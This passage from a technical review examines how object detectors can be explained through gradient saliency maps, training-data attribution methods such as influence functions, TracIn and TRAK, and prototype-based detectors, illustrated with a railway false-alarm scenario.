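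In a crowd, ODAM's maps can still extend onto a neighbour. To reduce this, Zhao and Chan add two terms to the detector's training. One rewards similar maps for candidates on the same person, and the other rewards different maps for candidates on different people. The share of the map inside the true box on COCO rises to 79.6%, but insertion falls to 46.7 and deletion worsens to 74.5. They describe this as a trade-off, since a map that separates objects cleanly leaves out the context. The extra training also changes the detector, so the maps no longer explain the original one.

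The separated maps are also useful for detection itself. Ordinary NMS deletes one of two heavily overlapping boxes, but Zhao and Chan's version keeps both if the boxes' maps have a correlation of at most 0.2. With this change, FCOS found 95.5% of the people in CrowdHuman, up from 93.2%, but the time per image rose from 0.114 to 0.178 seconds.

### From feature maps to pixels

*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for explaining detectors, computes gradients back to the input pixels. This avoids enlarging a coarse feature map, but the resulting saliency map is usually noisier.

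DExT explains the label by starting from the raw class score, before the network converts it into a probability. It explains the box with one map each for the left, top, right and bottom coordinates. Detectors usually predict these coordinates as offsets from a starting box, called an anchor. DExT first converts the offsets into positions in the image, so that the gradient relates to the edge the operator sees rather than to a correction to the anchor.

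DExT offers four ways to turn gradients into saliency maps. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients as they pass back through the layers. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image changes gradually from a blank one to the real one, which helps when the final score no longer responds to small changes. The other two methods combine each of these with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues rate SmoothGrad with guided backpropagation best overall, partly based on user preferences.

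The tests covered three convolutional detectors. In some images, the four box maps for EfficientDet-D0 matched the corresponding edges, while those for Faster R-CNN had a sharp checkerboard pattern. Six versions of SSD with different feature extractors also gave visibly different maps for the same wall in a marine-debris image. One showed thin horizontal lines, another showed a thick continuous band, and a third highlighted other objects. These differences could come from what each detector uses or just from how gradients travel through its layers, and looking at the maps isn't enough to tell which.

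The toolkit can explain a wrong label by starting from the score of either the label the detector chose or the correct label. When EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat, the map highlighted parts of the dog and a striped pattern along its edge. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the detector had mistaken the pattern for a long tail, though the map alone can't confirm this.

Relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the score instead of measuring sensitivity. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two inputs contributed to its activation in the ratio 2 to 1, it passes 4 to one input and 2 to the other. Repeating this through every layer spreads the original score over the pixels. Contrastive Relevance Propagation, which Padmanabhan and colleagues describe among earlier work, does this separately for the label and the box in SSD. Its rules are specific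 to SSD, so an engineer has to work out new ones to use it on another detector.

### Where people look and what the detector uses

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, developed a formula very close to ODAM's at about the same time. Their FullGrad-CAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own location, without blurring. FullGrad-CAM++ also sets negative gradients to zero first, so that the map includes only features whose increase would raise the score. Both methods scale each detection's map to between 0 and 1, then add the maps into a single one for all the objects in the image.

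To compare these saliency maps with human attention, Liu and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people searching driving photographs for cars, trucks and buses. Forty-nine people viewed one set of 160 photographs, and 27 viewed another. The researchers blurred the points where people looked into an attention map for each photograph. They then tested each attention map as if it were an explanation of the detector, by inserting and deleting image regions in order of how much attention people gave them.

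The participants knew nothing about the two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, yet their attention maps were more faithful than the gradient maps in most of the tests. FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++ seemed to do better only in the deletion test on Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues distrust that result because the maps for Faster R-CNN are fragmented, which can distort deletion scores. They attribute the fragmentation to a step that resamples the features of each candidate box on a 7 by 7 grid. This step may also explain the checkerboards in DExT's maps.

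Liu and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers. On 144 photographs, Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-50 and Xception were more faithful than maps of human attention. They conclude that people and detectors use similar features, which the gradient methods fail to capture, while people and classifiers use partly different ones.

Their remedy, HAG-XAI, adjusts the gradient formula until its maps resemble human attention. It learns only eight numbers. Four weight the positive and negative gradients and activations, and the other four set the width and strength of two blurs, one on the gradients and one on the finished map. With so few settings, it can't learn to draw a car-shaped patch wherever a person would expect one, and the map still comes from the detector's gradients and activations.

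For detectors, the adjusted maps were more similar to human attention and more faithful than the other gradient maps, again except on the deletion test for Faster R-CNN. For classifiers, the adjustment made the maps more similar to human attention but, in most cases, slightly less faithful. This fits the earlier comparison, because imitating human attention makes maps more faithful only where that attention matches what the model uses better than the existing maps do.

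Most of the improvement in faithfulness for detectors seems to come from blurring. Liu and colleagues switched the parts of their method on and off and measured insertion, where higher is better:

| | No additions | Blurring only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.056 | 0.132 | 0.129 |

The human data helped determine the blur width, a much smaller contribution than the phrase "human attention-guided" suggests. This also makes the success of the human maps less surprising, since they are smooth patches over vehicles.

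The settings carried over to 5,000 COCO images, where HAG-XAI scored 0.133 on insertion and Grad-CAM scored 0.109. FullGrad-CAM++ scored only 0.004, although, like ODAM, it gives every location its own weight. The missing blur probably explains much of the gap between this score and ODAM's good results.

These findings don't mean an operator can judge a map by how natural it looks. Across individual images, the correlation between a FullGrad map's similarity to human attention and its insertion score was only 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, and there was no significant correlation with deletion. HAG-XAI's maps were also more similar to human attention on photographs degraded by darkness, blur, shadow or reflections (0.71 against 0.65 for YOLOv5s), but there was no significant difference in faithfulness.

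### Aerial images and current YOLO models

A study of vehicles photographed from aircraft shows why unblurred gradients work so badly on YOLO detectors. For *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a master's thesis written in collaboration with the German Aerospace Center, Ben Hassine (2026) trained a large YOLOv11 model on images containing 215,986 marked vehicles. The thesis compares D-RISE and D-CLOSE, which need 1,000 to 5,000 runs of the detector per explanation, with gradient methods, which need one run and a backward pass.

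For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv11 produces 8,400 candidate boxes from three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. Each candidate comes from a single cell, so the gradient of its confidence is zero almost everywhere in the last feature maps, and often only one to five cells have a non-zero gradient. HiResCAM, which uses the same product of gradients and activations as FullGrad-CAM, produces a map that shows a small blob near the centre of the box when enlarged to the size of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid, which spreads the effect of the few non-zero ones across it and makes the map noisy.

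Enlarging the map also puts the evidence in the wrong place. A cell that covers 8 by 8 pixels on the grid responds to a much larger area of the image, called its receptive field, because every earlier layer has mixed in information from neighbouring cells. Ben Hassine recovers this area by computing a second gradient, from the activations of each contributing cell back to the pixels. The method blurs the resulting area, weights it by the cell's HiResCAM value and adds up the areas for all the contributing cells. It repeats this for every candidate whose IoU with the target is above 0.45 and averages the maps, giving more weight to confident candidates.

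The thesis compares the methods on what appear to be three example images. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

| | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | With receptive fields | D-RISE | D-CLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.163 | −0.174 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Second example | 0.519 | 0.362 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| Third example | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.589 | 0.393 | 0.595 |

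(The thesis misprints two of the differences for the second example, so these figures come from its separate insertion and deletion scores.)

With receptive fields, the gradient method matches the masking methods on these three examples and clearly beats the other gradient methods, but three are far too few to show that it does so in general. It also takes more computation than "one run", because each contributing cell of each overlapping candidate needs its own backward pass. Ten candidates with three cells each would need 30 passes for the receptive fields alone, which is still far below 1,000. Ben Hassine reports that the method is about ten times faster than masking.

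The maps highlighted roofs and shadows on correctly detected vehicles. Like ODAM and DExT, the method can also explain the width or height of a box, which is useful when a detector finds the vehicle but draws the box too wide.

Plain Grad-CAM is still used on recent YOLO models despite these problems. *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025) applied it to images of coral and found that the maps contradicted the usual accuracy measures. In the maps, YOLOv8 seemed to do better after training on a quarter of the data than on all of it, so a developer who trusted them might choose the worse detector. The study attributes the contradiction to Grad-CAM, which assumes a single class prediction, while YOLO predicts in every grid cell.

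The evidence on whether gradients or masks give more faithful maps is mixed. Two gradient methods beat the mask method D-RISE: ODAM in Zhao and Chan's tests, and SSGrad-CAM++ in the main comparison by Yamauchi and colleagues. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found the reverse for classifiers of semiconductor wafer maps. It tested RISE, the classifier method that D-RISE extends, on 198 samples. RISE had deletion scores of 0.09 to 0.13, where lower is better, while the methods built on each network's own gradients or attention had 0.22 to 0.54. The deletion test favors RISE because it hides pixels in much the same way, but the gap is large.

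Most of the differences between the classifiers disappeared when RISE was used to explain all of them, so the differences had come largely from the explanation methods. RISE needed 4,000 runs per sample, and the study suggests using it as a reference for offline checks. On the railway, the operator could see a gradient map immediately, and a developer could compare a sample of those maps with slower masking maps the next day.

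## Explaining a detection by training images

A saliency map that highlights the round plate on the signpost shows the operator which part of the image led to the false "person" detection, but not why the detector associates a round plate with a person. The detector learned that association from its training images, so another group of methods explains a detection by retrieving some of those images.

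These methods look for training objects that are similar to the target detection or that influenced it, two properties that people often confuse. A training object is similar if it produces nearly the same numbers inside the network as the detection, and influential if the detector would have given a different score without it. A photograph of a worker in a round white helmet may be very similar to the signpost but have had almost no effect on its score, because the training set contains hundreds of such photographs. A bollard mislabelled as "person" may be less similar to the signpost but have raised its score much more.

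### Finding similar training objects

Researchers developed this kind of retrieval for image classifiers, which compare whole images. The version below, for a single detection, is an untested adaptation.

1. Before the detector goes into service, a developer runs it on all the training images. For every hand-drawn box, a program averages the feature-map cells inside the box and stores the resulting list of numbers with the object's label.
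2. For the target detection, the program averages the cells inside the detector's box in the same way.
3. It compares this list with every stored list, for instance by cosine similarity.
4. It returns the closest training objects with their labels and similarities.

Suppose the feature map has only three channels, which respond to round shapes, vertical edges and the texture of cloth. The signpost's box has average activations of 6, 3 and 2, and a traffic light's box has 8, 4 and 1. The cosine between these two vectors is (6 × 8 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 1) / (7 × 9) = 62 / 63, or about 0.98, where 7 and 9 are the vectors' lengths.

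| Training object | Activations | Cosine, whole box | Straight-line distance, whole box | Cosine, lower half of the signpost's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8, 4, 1 | 0.98 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| Person in a round helmet | 4, 4, 2 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| Person under an umbrella | 6, 6, 7 | 0.88 | 5.8 | 0.93 |

All three neighbours have something round on top, so the operator might expect the same false alarm at similar posts. But which neighbour is nearest depends on the distance measure and the crop, and she sees neither choice. The traffic light is nearest by cosine similarity and the person in the helmet by straight-line distance, because cosine similarity does not depend on how strong the activations are overall. The lower half of the box contains only the post, with activations of 2, 4 and 2. For that crop, the person in the helmet is nearest and the traffic light ranks last.

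The choice of layer may matter even more. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so a search using their features might return grey poles of any class. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) uses the features that a classifier computes just before its final layer. *CoProNN* (2024) also works with the last layer, although it searches generated images that illustrate concepts. Features this late in the network mostly separate the classes, so the neighbours will tend to have the label that the detector has already given. An operator who sees three training images of people displayed beside the signpost may take them as independent support for the label, although they add little information beyond the score.

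The store holds only objects that somebody marked, so a signpost that was treated as background during training can't appear among the neighbours. If people had marked only persons, every neighbour of every detection would be a person.

A nearest-neighbour search always returns an object, however distant. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes a rule that accepts a neighbour only within a set distance, so the search can return nothing for an unfamiliar input. It also proposes testing faithfulness by checking whether inputs with the same nearest neighbour get the same prediction. If the signpost and a litter bin both have the person in the helmet as their nearest neighbour, but the detector reports only the signpost as a person, the neighbour leaves out something that affects the output.

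*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out that in classifiers that predict by looking up neighbours, the retrieved examples drive the prediction. A convolutional detector's training images affect a new detection only through the weights, and similarity in the feature map doesn't show how training produced those weights.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the network and see how the output changes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this the counterfactual question behind influence functions. Answering it exactly takes one full training run per example.

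Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the answer from the finished network. They use the loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example and that training tries to reduce. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the influence of a training example z on a test example t as

I(z, t) = −g<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>z</sub>

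where g<sub>t</sub> and g<sub>z</sub> are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, here with respect to the weights instead of the activations. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the training data hold a weight firmly in place and a single example can barely move it.

In a network with two weights, let the test gradient be (2, 1) and the curvature be 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Training example A has the gradient (4, 0) and B has (0, 3). Multiplying the gradients gives 2 × 4 = 8 for A and 1 × 3 = 3 for B, so A seems more important. Dividing by the curvature reverses the order, with an influence I of −8 / 4 = −2 for A and −3 / 1 = −3 for B. The negative sign means giving the example more weight would lower the test loss, so both examples help. Removing one of n training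 examples changes the test loss by about −I / n. With 1,000 examples, removing B would raise it by about 0.003.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a loss shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks don't have such a loss, and developers usually stop training before the loss settles. H may then have no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant, called damping, to its diagonal. H is also too large to compute directly. ResNet-50, a classifier that many detectors use to extract features, has 25.5 million weights, so its H would have about 650 trillion entries. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two common approximations. LiSSA refines an estimate repeatedly, often over thousands of steps, while EK-FAC replaces each layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices.

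### TracIn and TRAK

Influence functions are computed only from the finished network, so they miss how an example affected the network during training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) stresses this limitation for models trained in several stages. Most detectors are trained this way, since developers start from a trained classifier.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the training instead. Whenever the network trains on an example, the weights move a little, and the loss on the test example falls or rises. Their method, TracIn, adds up these changes. Recording every step would be impractical, so it uses checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save along the way:

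TracIn(z, t) = Σ<sub>i</sub> η<sub>i</sub> g<sub>z</sub>(w<sub>i</sub>) · g<sub>t</sub>(w<sub>i</sub>)

Here w<sub>i</sub> are the weights at checkpoint i and η<sub>i</sub> is the step size at that checkpoint. Suppose there are two checkpoints and the step size is 0.1 at both. At the first, the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and their dot product is 5. At the second, they are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their dot product is −1. The score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The first term is positive and the second is negative, so the example helped early in training and did slight harm later. A positive score means that the example lowered the test loss, whereas influence functions use the opposite sign convention.

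Leave-one-out influence and TracIn also treat near-duplicates differently. If the training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of the same helmet, removing one changes almost nothing, so the leave-one-out influence of each is close to zero. TracIn gives each a share of the credit. TracIn therefore seems better suited to video filmed from a train, where neighbouring frames are almost the same.

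Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss, because a wrongly labelled image is an outlier, and training on it is mostly what lowers its loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and a third method. A developer using such a ranking has to decide how far down to check, and *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) found that TracIn's accuracy dropped substantially when this threshold was too high or too low. Finding wrong labels is useful, but it doesn't prove that TracIn's scores explain a particular prediction.

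In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) set a harder test, in which a method's scores for a prediction should forecast what the network would output after training on only part of the data. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. For every test image, they added up the scores of the training images in each half and checked whether these sums ranked the halves in the same order as the actual outputs did.

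Their own method computes its scores in five steps.

1. It treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values. Each example can then be represented by the gradient of the network's output.
2. It compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to a much shorter list by multiplying it with a matrix of random numbers. The products between gradients stay nearly the same.
3. It applies a known formula for influence in logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the compressed gradients.
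4. It averages the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, because two training runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently.
5. It sets small scores to zero, since a prediction usually depends on only a few training examples.

For one network, the scores from step 3 are

φ(t)<sup>T</sup> (Φ<sup>T</sup>Φ)<sup>−1</sup> Φ<sup>T</sup> Q

where φ(t) is the compressed gradient for the test example and Φ contains those of all the training examples, one per row. The matrix Φ<sup>T</sup>Φ does the job of the Hessian. If each gradient has 1,000 numbers after compression, this matrix has a million entries instead of hundreds of trillions. Q multiplies each training example's score by one minus the probability that the network gives to its correct label, so examples that the network already classifies with confidence count for little.

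On image classifiers and a language model, TRAK did about as well as datamodels, the best earlier method, which has to train thousands of networks. TRAK needed less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Influence functions and TracIn did much worse than TRAK at the same speed. But the railway can't retrain the supplier's detector on parts of the training set, and may not have the training images at all.

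### Many objects and one loss

Using training images to explain a detection is more complicated than using them to explain a classification, because a detector's training image can contain dozens of objects, whereas a classifier's has one label. The detector's loss also combines errors from wrong classes, badly fitting boxes, and background regions that score as objects.

A training image might show one worker, marked as "person", and three unmarked signposts. Training on the worker makes round shapes count more towards "person", and training on the signposts as background has the opposite effect. If the TracIn scores for the false alarm are 0.5 from the worker and −0.6 from the signposts, the image's total score is −0.1. The image then looks nearly irrelevant, although parts of it had strong effects in both directions.

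With influence functions and TracIn, however, a developer can compute a separate score for each object and each kind of error, and these add up exactly to the score of the image. This works because both methods' scores are proportional to the training gradient, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Crowded images may still dominate the ranking because many objects together can produce a large gradient. A common remedy is to use the cosine of the two gradients instead. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes the same remedy for language models, where long answers would otherwise dominate. But with the cosine, the scores of the separate objects no longer add up to the score of the image.

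The developer must also choose whether to explain the class or the box coordinates, as with gradient maps such as those of *ODSmoothGrad* (2023), and the two could have different influential examples. A loss also needs a correct answer to compare the output with, and nobody has supplied one at the moment of the false alarm. The developer can treat the detector's own box and label as correct, but if the detection is very confident, the class loss is almost zero, and so is its gradient. Explaining the raw class score avoids this problem.

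For the crouching track worker, the relevant output is the "person" score of his best candidate box. The influential training images might show other crouching workers whom the annotators missed, because training treats unlabelled people as background. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) uses a trained detector's outputs, rather than influence estimates, to find overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and wrong classes in the training labels. In the paper's tests on COCO and other datasets, it found these errors more reliably than other label-quality scores did. A developer who suspects bad labels would probably do better to start with this method than with influence estimates.

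Few published works seem to apply influence estimates to detectors, and the closest ones don't explain single detections. *Influence Selection for Active Learning* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses influence functions to choose which unlabelled images people should label next. The method treats all sufficiently confident predicted boxes as correct, computes one gradient for the whole image and estimates the image's effect on the loss over a reference set. This saved at least 16% of the labelling effort on COCO compared with other selection methods. Thörnblom applies influence functions to pedestrian detection in a student project at Chalmers University of Technology, *Predicting Impact of Training Data for Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, and notes that earlier successes came from much smaller images. The per-object scores above, like the retrieval procedure, are therefore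 adapted from classifier methods.

### Regions of the training images

Even the right training image may be hard to interpret when it contains several objects, such as a worker, a cabinet and four posts. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine influence with saliency maps to show which part of a training image mattered for a given test image. They compute the cosine between the loss gradients of the two images, map the gradient of this cosine with respect to each pixel of the training image, and smooth the map with SmoothGrad, using 50 noisy copies. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for influence methods, describes the cosine score as a special case of TracIn that uses only the final checkpoint.

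The resulting map highlights parts of the training image, and which parts it highlights depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when the test image showed a dog. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* first isolates several parts of the test image, then searches the nearest training images for the regions from which the classifier learned each part. Because it searches only the nearest neighbours, it can't find an influential training image that looks different from the test image.

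In one of Bacha and George's cases, a classifier had to tell sheep from cows, and every training image of a sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner. The classifier then mistook sheep for cows in images without the square. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one such image, which didn't explain the mistake, because the cause was the missing square. The map for the most influential training image highlighted the square. A detector might similarly miss a track worker in a dark coat if nearly everyone in its training images wore an orange vest, and a saliency map of the worker's image couldn't highlight the missing vest.

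They also tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. They kept only the most important pixels of one image, filled in the rest with the dataset's average colour, trained the network on this image for one step and measured the change in the loss on the other image. The loss fell by 0.078 with the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 with a random 20%. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70%. This supports the maps, but the cosine score is built to predict the effect of such a small step. The images were also held out from training, so the test measures what the network would learn from them next, not what it had learned from its training images.

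### How reliable influence estimates are

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence functions with retraining. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. They removed these one at a time, trained the finished network a little longer without the removed image and recorded the change in the test loss. The table lists the networks from simplest to deepest and gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

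| Classifier | MNIST, test image with the highest loss | MNIST, test image with the median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were good for the small network and poor for ResNet-50, the network most like those inside detectors. All these networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Without it, the small network's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.35. The estimates were usually better for the image with the highest loss, which is mildly encouraging for explaining errors.

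On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million training photographs, both correlations were below 0.15 for two random test images. But this measurement is doubtful. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the images for two more rounds, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Changes that large would hide any effect of removing a single photograph. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead, as Park and colleagues later did with random halves.

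Later work has partly defended influence functions. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, consider the cause of the fragility unresolved and examine how researchers validate the estimates. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the scores can still agree with a different measure, the proximal Bregman response function, which roughly describes how the finished network would adjust to removing a training example while staying close to its present state. However, an operator who is told that a detection occurred because of a particular image will take this to mean that the detector would behave differently if retrained without it.

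The method may also return different training images for nearly the same scene. In the influence formula, only the test gradient depends on the new image, and *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that a small change to the image shifts this gradient more when the image has more pixels. Camera frames from a train have far more pixels than CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images. Two frames a fraction of a second apart could therefore produce different lists of influential training images even if the detection hardly changes.

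### Similar examples are not always influential

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, influential training images can be expected to look similar to the test image. In Park and colleagues' examples, most of the images with the highest TRAK scores belonged to the same class as the test image and showed similar things. But a training image that looks similar is not necessarily influential. Park and colleagues also tested scores based on feature similarity and gradient agreement, but neither could meaningfully predict what happened after retraining, even though the retrieved images often looked convincing.

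Bacha and George met the same problem when they tried influence functions. The top images were often outliers or had an unusually high loss. Such images have large gradients, so they rank highly for many unrelated test images. Bacha and George chose the cosine partly because it removes this advantage and returns images that resemble the test image. These examples are more plausible to a person, but the cosine measures gradient agreement, and this type of score failed Park and colleagues' retraining test.

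For the false alarm at the signpost, the system can retrieve similar training objects while the train waits, because this takes one run of the detector and a comparison with stored numbers. The screen should label them "similar objects", not "reasons", and only experiments with people can show whether they help the operator decide. Influence scores suit the developer better, who can correct or remove the highest-ranked training objects, retrain the detector and check whether it still classifies the signpost as a person.

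## Detectors built on prototypes

Prototypes, unlike retrieved training images, are part of the model, which must compare the image with them to produce an output. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that later prototype models build on. Its prototypes represent parts of objects, such as a blue jay's head. Training requires a label for each image, but the parts need not be marked. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary network of the same design.

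### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet first uses a convolutional network to compute a feature map, in which each cell holds a list of numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same length and belongs to one class.

1. For each prototype, ProtoPNet measures the distance d to every cell and keeps only the smallest.
2. It converts this distance into a similarity. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, write the formula as ln(1/(d + ε) + 1), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
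3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class and adds up the results to get the class scores.

Suppose a classifier of this kind receives a crop of the signpost and must classify it as "person" or "signal". It has one prototype for each class: a helmet for "person" and a signal lamp for "signal". The numbers are invented, and ε is small enough to ignore.

| | Helmet prototype | Lamp prototype |
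|---|---|---|
| Distance to the plate | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the post | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Similarity, from the smaller distance | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| Weight for "person" | 1 | −0.5 |
| Weight for "signal" | −0.5 | 1 |

The score for "person" is 2.40 − 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.85, and the score for "signal" is 1.10 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.10. The classifier therefore predicts "person", with a probability of about 88%. Without the helmet prototype, the scores would be −0.55 and 1.10, and the classifier would predict "signal".

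The negative weights come from Carmichael and colleagues' description. *This looks like what?*, a survey of these models by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes all the weights as positive, which would mean that each prototype can only add evidence.

The training loss has one term that rewards correct labels and two that shape the prototypes. The first of these two pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and the second pushes the patches away from prototypes of other classes. Training then replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar training patch from its class, and finally adjusts the weights. Because each prototype now corresponds to a training patch, the screen can show the helmet patch next to the plate that matched it.

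ProtoPNet keeps only the best match in the whole image, but a detector must report several people in different places. The two detectors below therefore keep a value for every location.

### PIEDet, a one-stage detector

*PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes to the part of a one-stage convolutional detector that assigns labels, and compares the resulting detector with YOLOv8. According to the paper, most earlier prototype detectors extended two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN and compared prototypes only with regions that the first stage proposed.

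PIEDet computes feature maps of an ordinary image at three resolutions, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. At each resolution it has one prototype per class and one for the background. It multiplies each cell's features by each prototype, number by number, adds the products and a constant for the class, and converts the sum into a response between 0 and 1. If the products for "person" add up to 2.0 and the constant is −1.1, the sum is 0.9 and the response is 0.71. A separate branch without prototypes predicts the edges of the box, so the prototypes can't explain why a box is too wide.

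Training combines the usual losses for labels and boxes with two new ones:

- The regularisation loss makes the prototypes roughly perpendicular to each other, so that a cell matching "person" doesn't automatically match "traffic light" too.
- The matching loss uses the hand-drawn boxes. It rewards cells inside a person's box for matching the "person" prototype and cells outside all boxes for matching the background. The finest resolution learns only from objects up to 32 pixels wide and tall, the middle one from objects up to 128 pixels, and the coarsest from objects of any size.

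PIEDet shows the user one heat map per class, so two people in a frame share a map. It makes the map by enlarging the responses from the three resolutions, averaging them and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling hides how strong the match was, so a weak best match for "person" on the crouching track worker looks as bright as a near-perfect match in another frame. An empty track would also get a bright spot somewhere. Although the responses are part of the detector, the map isn't an exact record of what produced a box, because it averages three resolutions and each box comes from only one.

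PIEDet also has no replacement step, so there is no training patch to show. Its prototypes are learned lists of numbers, one per class. The last classification layer of an ordinary YOLO detector also multiplies the features by one such list per class and adds a constant. PIEDet differs mainly in how it scales and trains these lists, so the name "prototype" somewhat overstates what they are.

Xiang and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, and averages the result over the classes. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5.

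| Test images | YOLOv8 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|
| ExDark (low light) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| RTTS (real haze) | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012-FOG (artificial haze) | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| VOC2012 (normal light) | 62.3 | 66.3 |

PIEDet is more accurate on all four sets and slightly faster, at 137 images a second against 133. However, the results come from a single random seed, and the RTTS test set has only 433 images, so the gain there could be due to chance. The gains also depend on which losses are added. Adding only the matching loss lowered the score on ExDark from 64.4 to 58.6, while adding only the regularisation loss raised it to 66.5.

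Xiang and colleagues argue that post-hoc maps can't guarantee faithfulness because they play no part in the prediction. Their own tests don't show that PIEDet's built-in maps are more faithful. ODAM, the gradient method with a weight for every location, had better deletion scores for class confidence on all three low-visibility sets (lower is better; on ExDark, it scored 0.357 against PIEDet's 0.379). PIEDet had better insertion scores on the two hazy sets, but ODAM had the better score on ExDark. The tests covered only correct detections with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5, so they didn't measure the faithfulness of maps for false alarms. PIEDet's clear advantage is that it needed only 40% to 64% of ODAM's time and about a tenth of its memory.

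### ProtoP-OD, a detection transformer

*ProtoP-OD* (Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues, 2024) adds a prototype layer to Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, so its results may not carry over to a purely convolutional one.

The layer sits between the convolutional feature extractor and the transformer. At every location of the feature map, it compares the features with 300 prototypes, usually three or four per class and seven for "person". It turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for a head prototype, 0.3 for a body prototype and 0.1 for all the others combined. The transformer receives only the information in these shares, so it can't use anything the prototypes don't capture.

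Training keeps Deformable DETR's losses for labels and boxes and adds an alignment loss. For each object, this loss is the negative logarithm of the total share held by the correct class's prototypes, a share that gives most weight to the centre of the true box. The loss on a person is 0.22 if the "person" prototypes have an 80% share and 1.61 if they have 20%.

The user can view a map of the whole image that shows each of the most active prototypes in its own colour. For a single detection, a second map shows these colours only where the transformer attended. In a photograph of children, one prototype marked bodies, another heads, another ties, and a fourth the space between people. The fourth could help an operator understand how the detector separates two people standing close together.

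But the colours have no names, so users have to work out what each prototype means by looking at many images. A prototype of the "person" class may also mark something other than a person. The alignment loss tends to assign background areas to the prototypes of common classes, and in a version with only 150 prototypes, one "person" prototype responded to both torsos and backgrounds. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also report that the detector can mislabel rare objects that often appear next to common ones, because it relies on the common class's prototypes.

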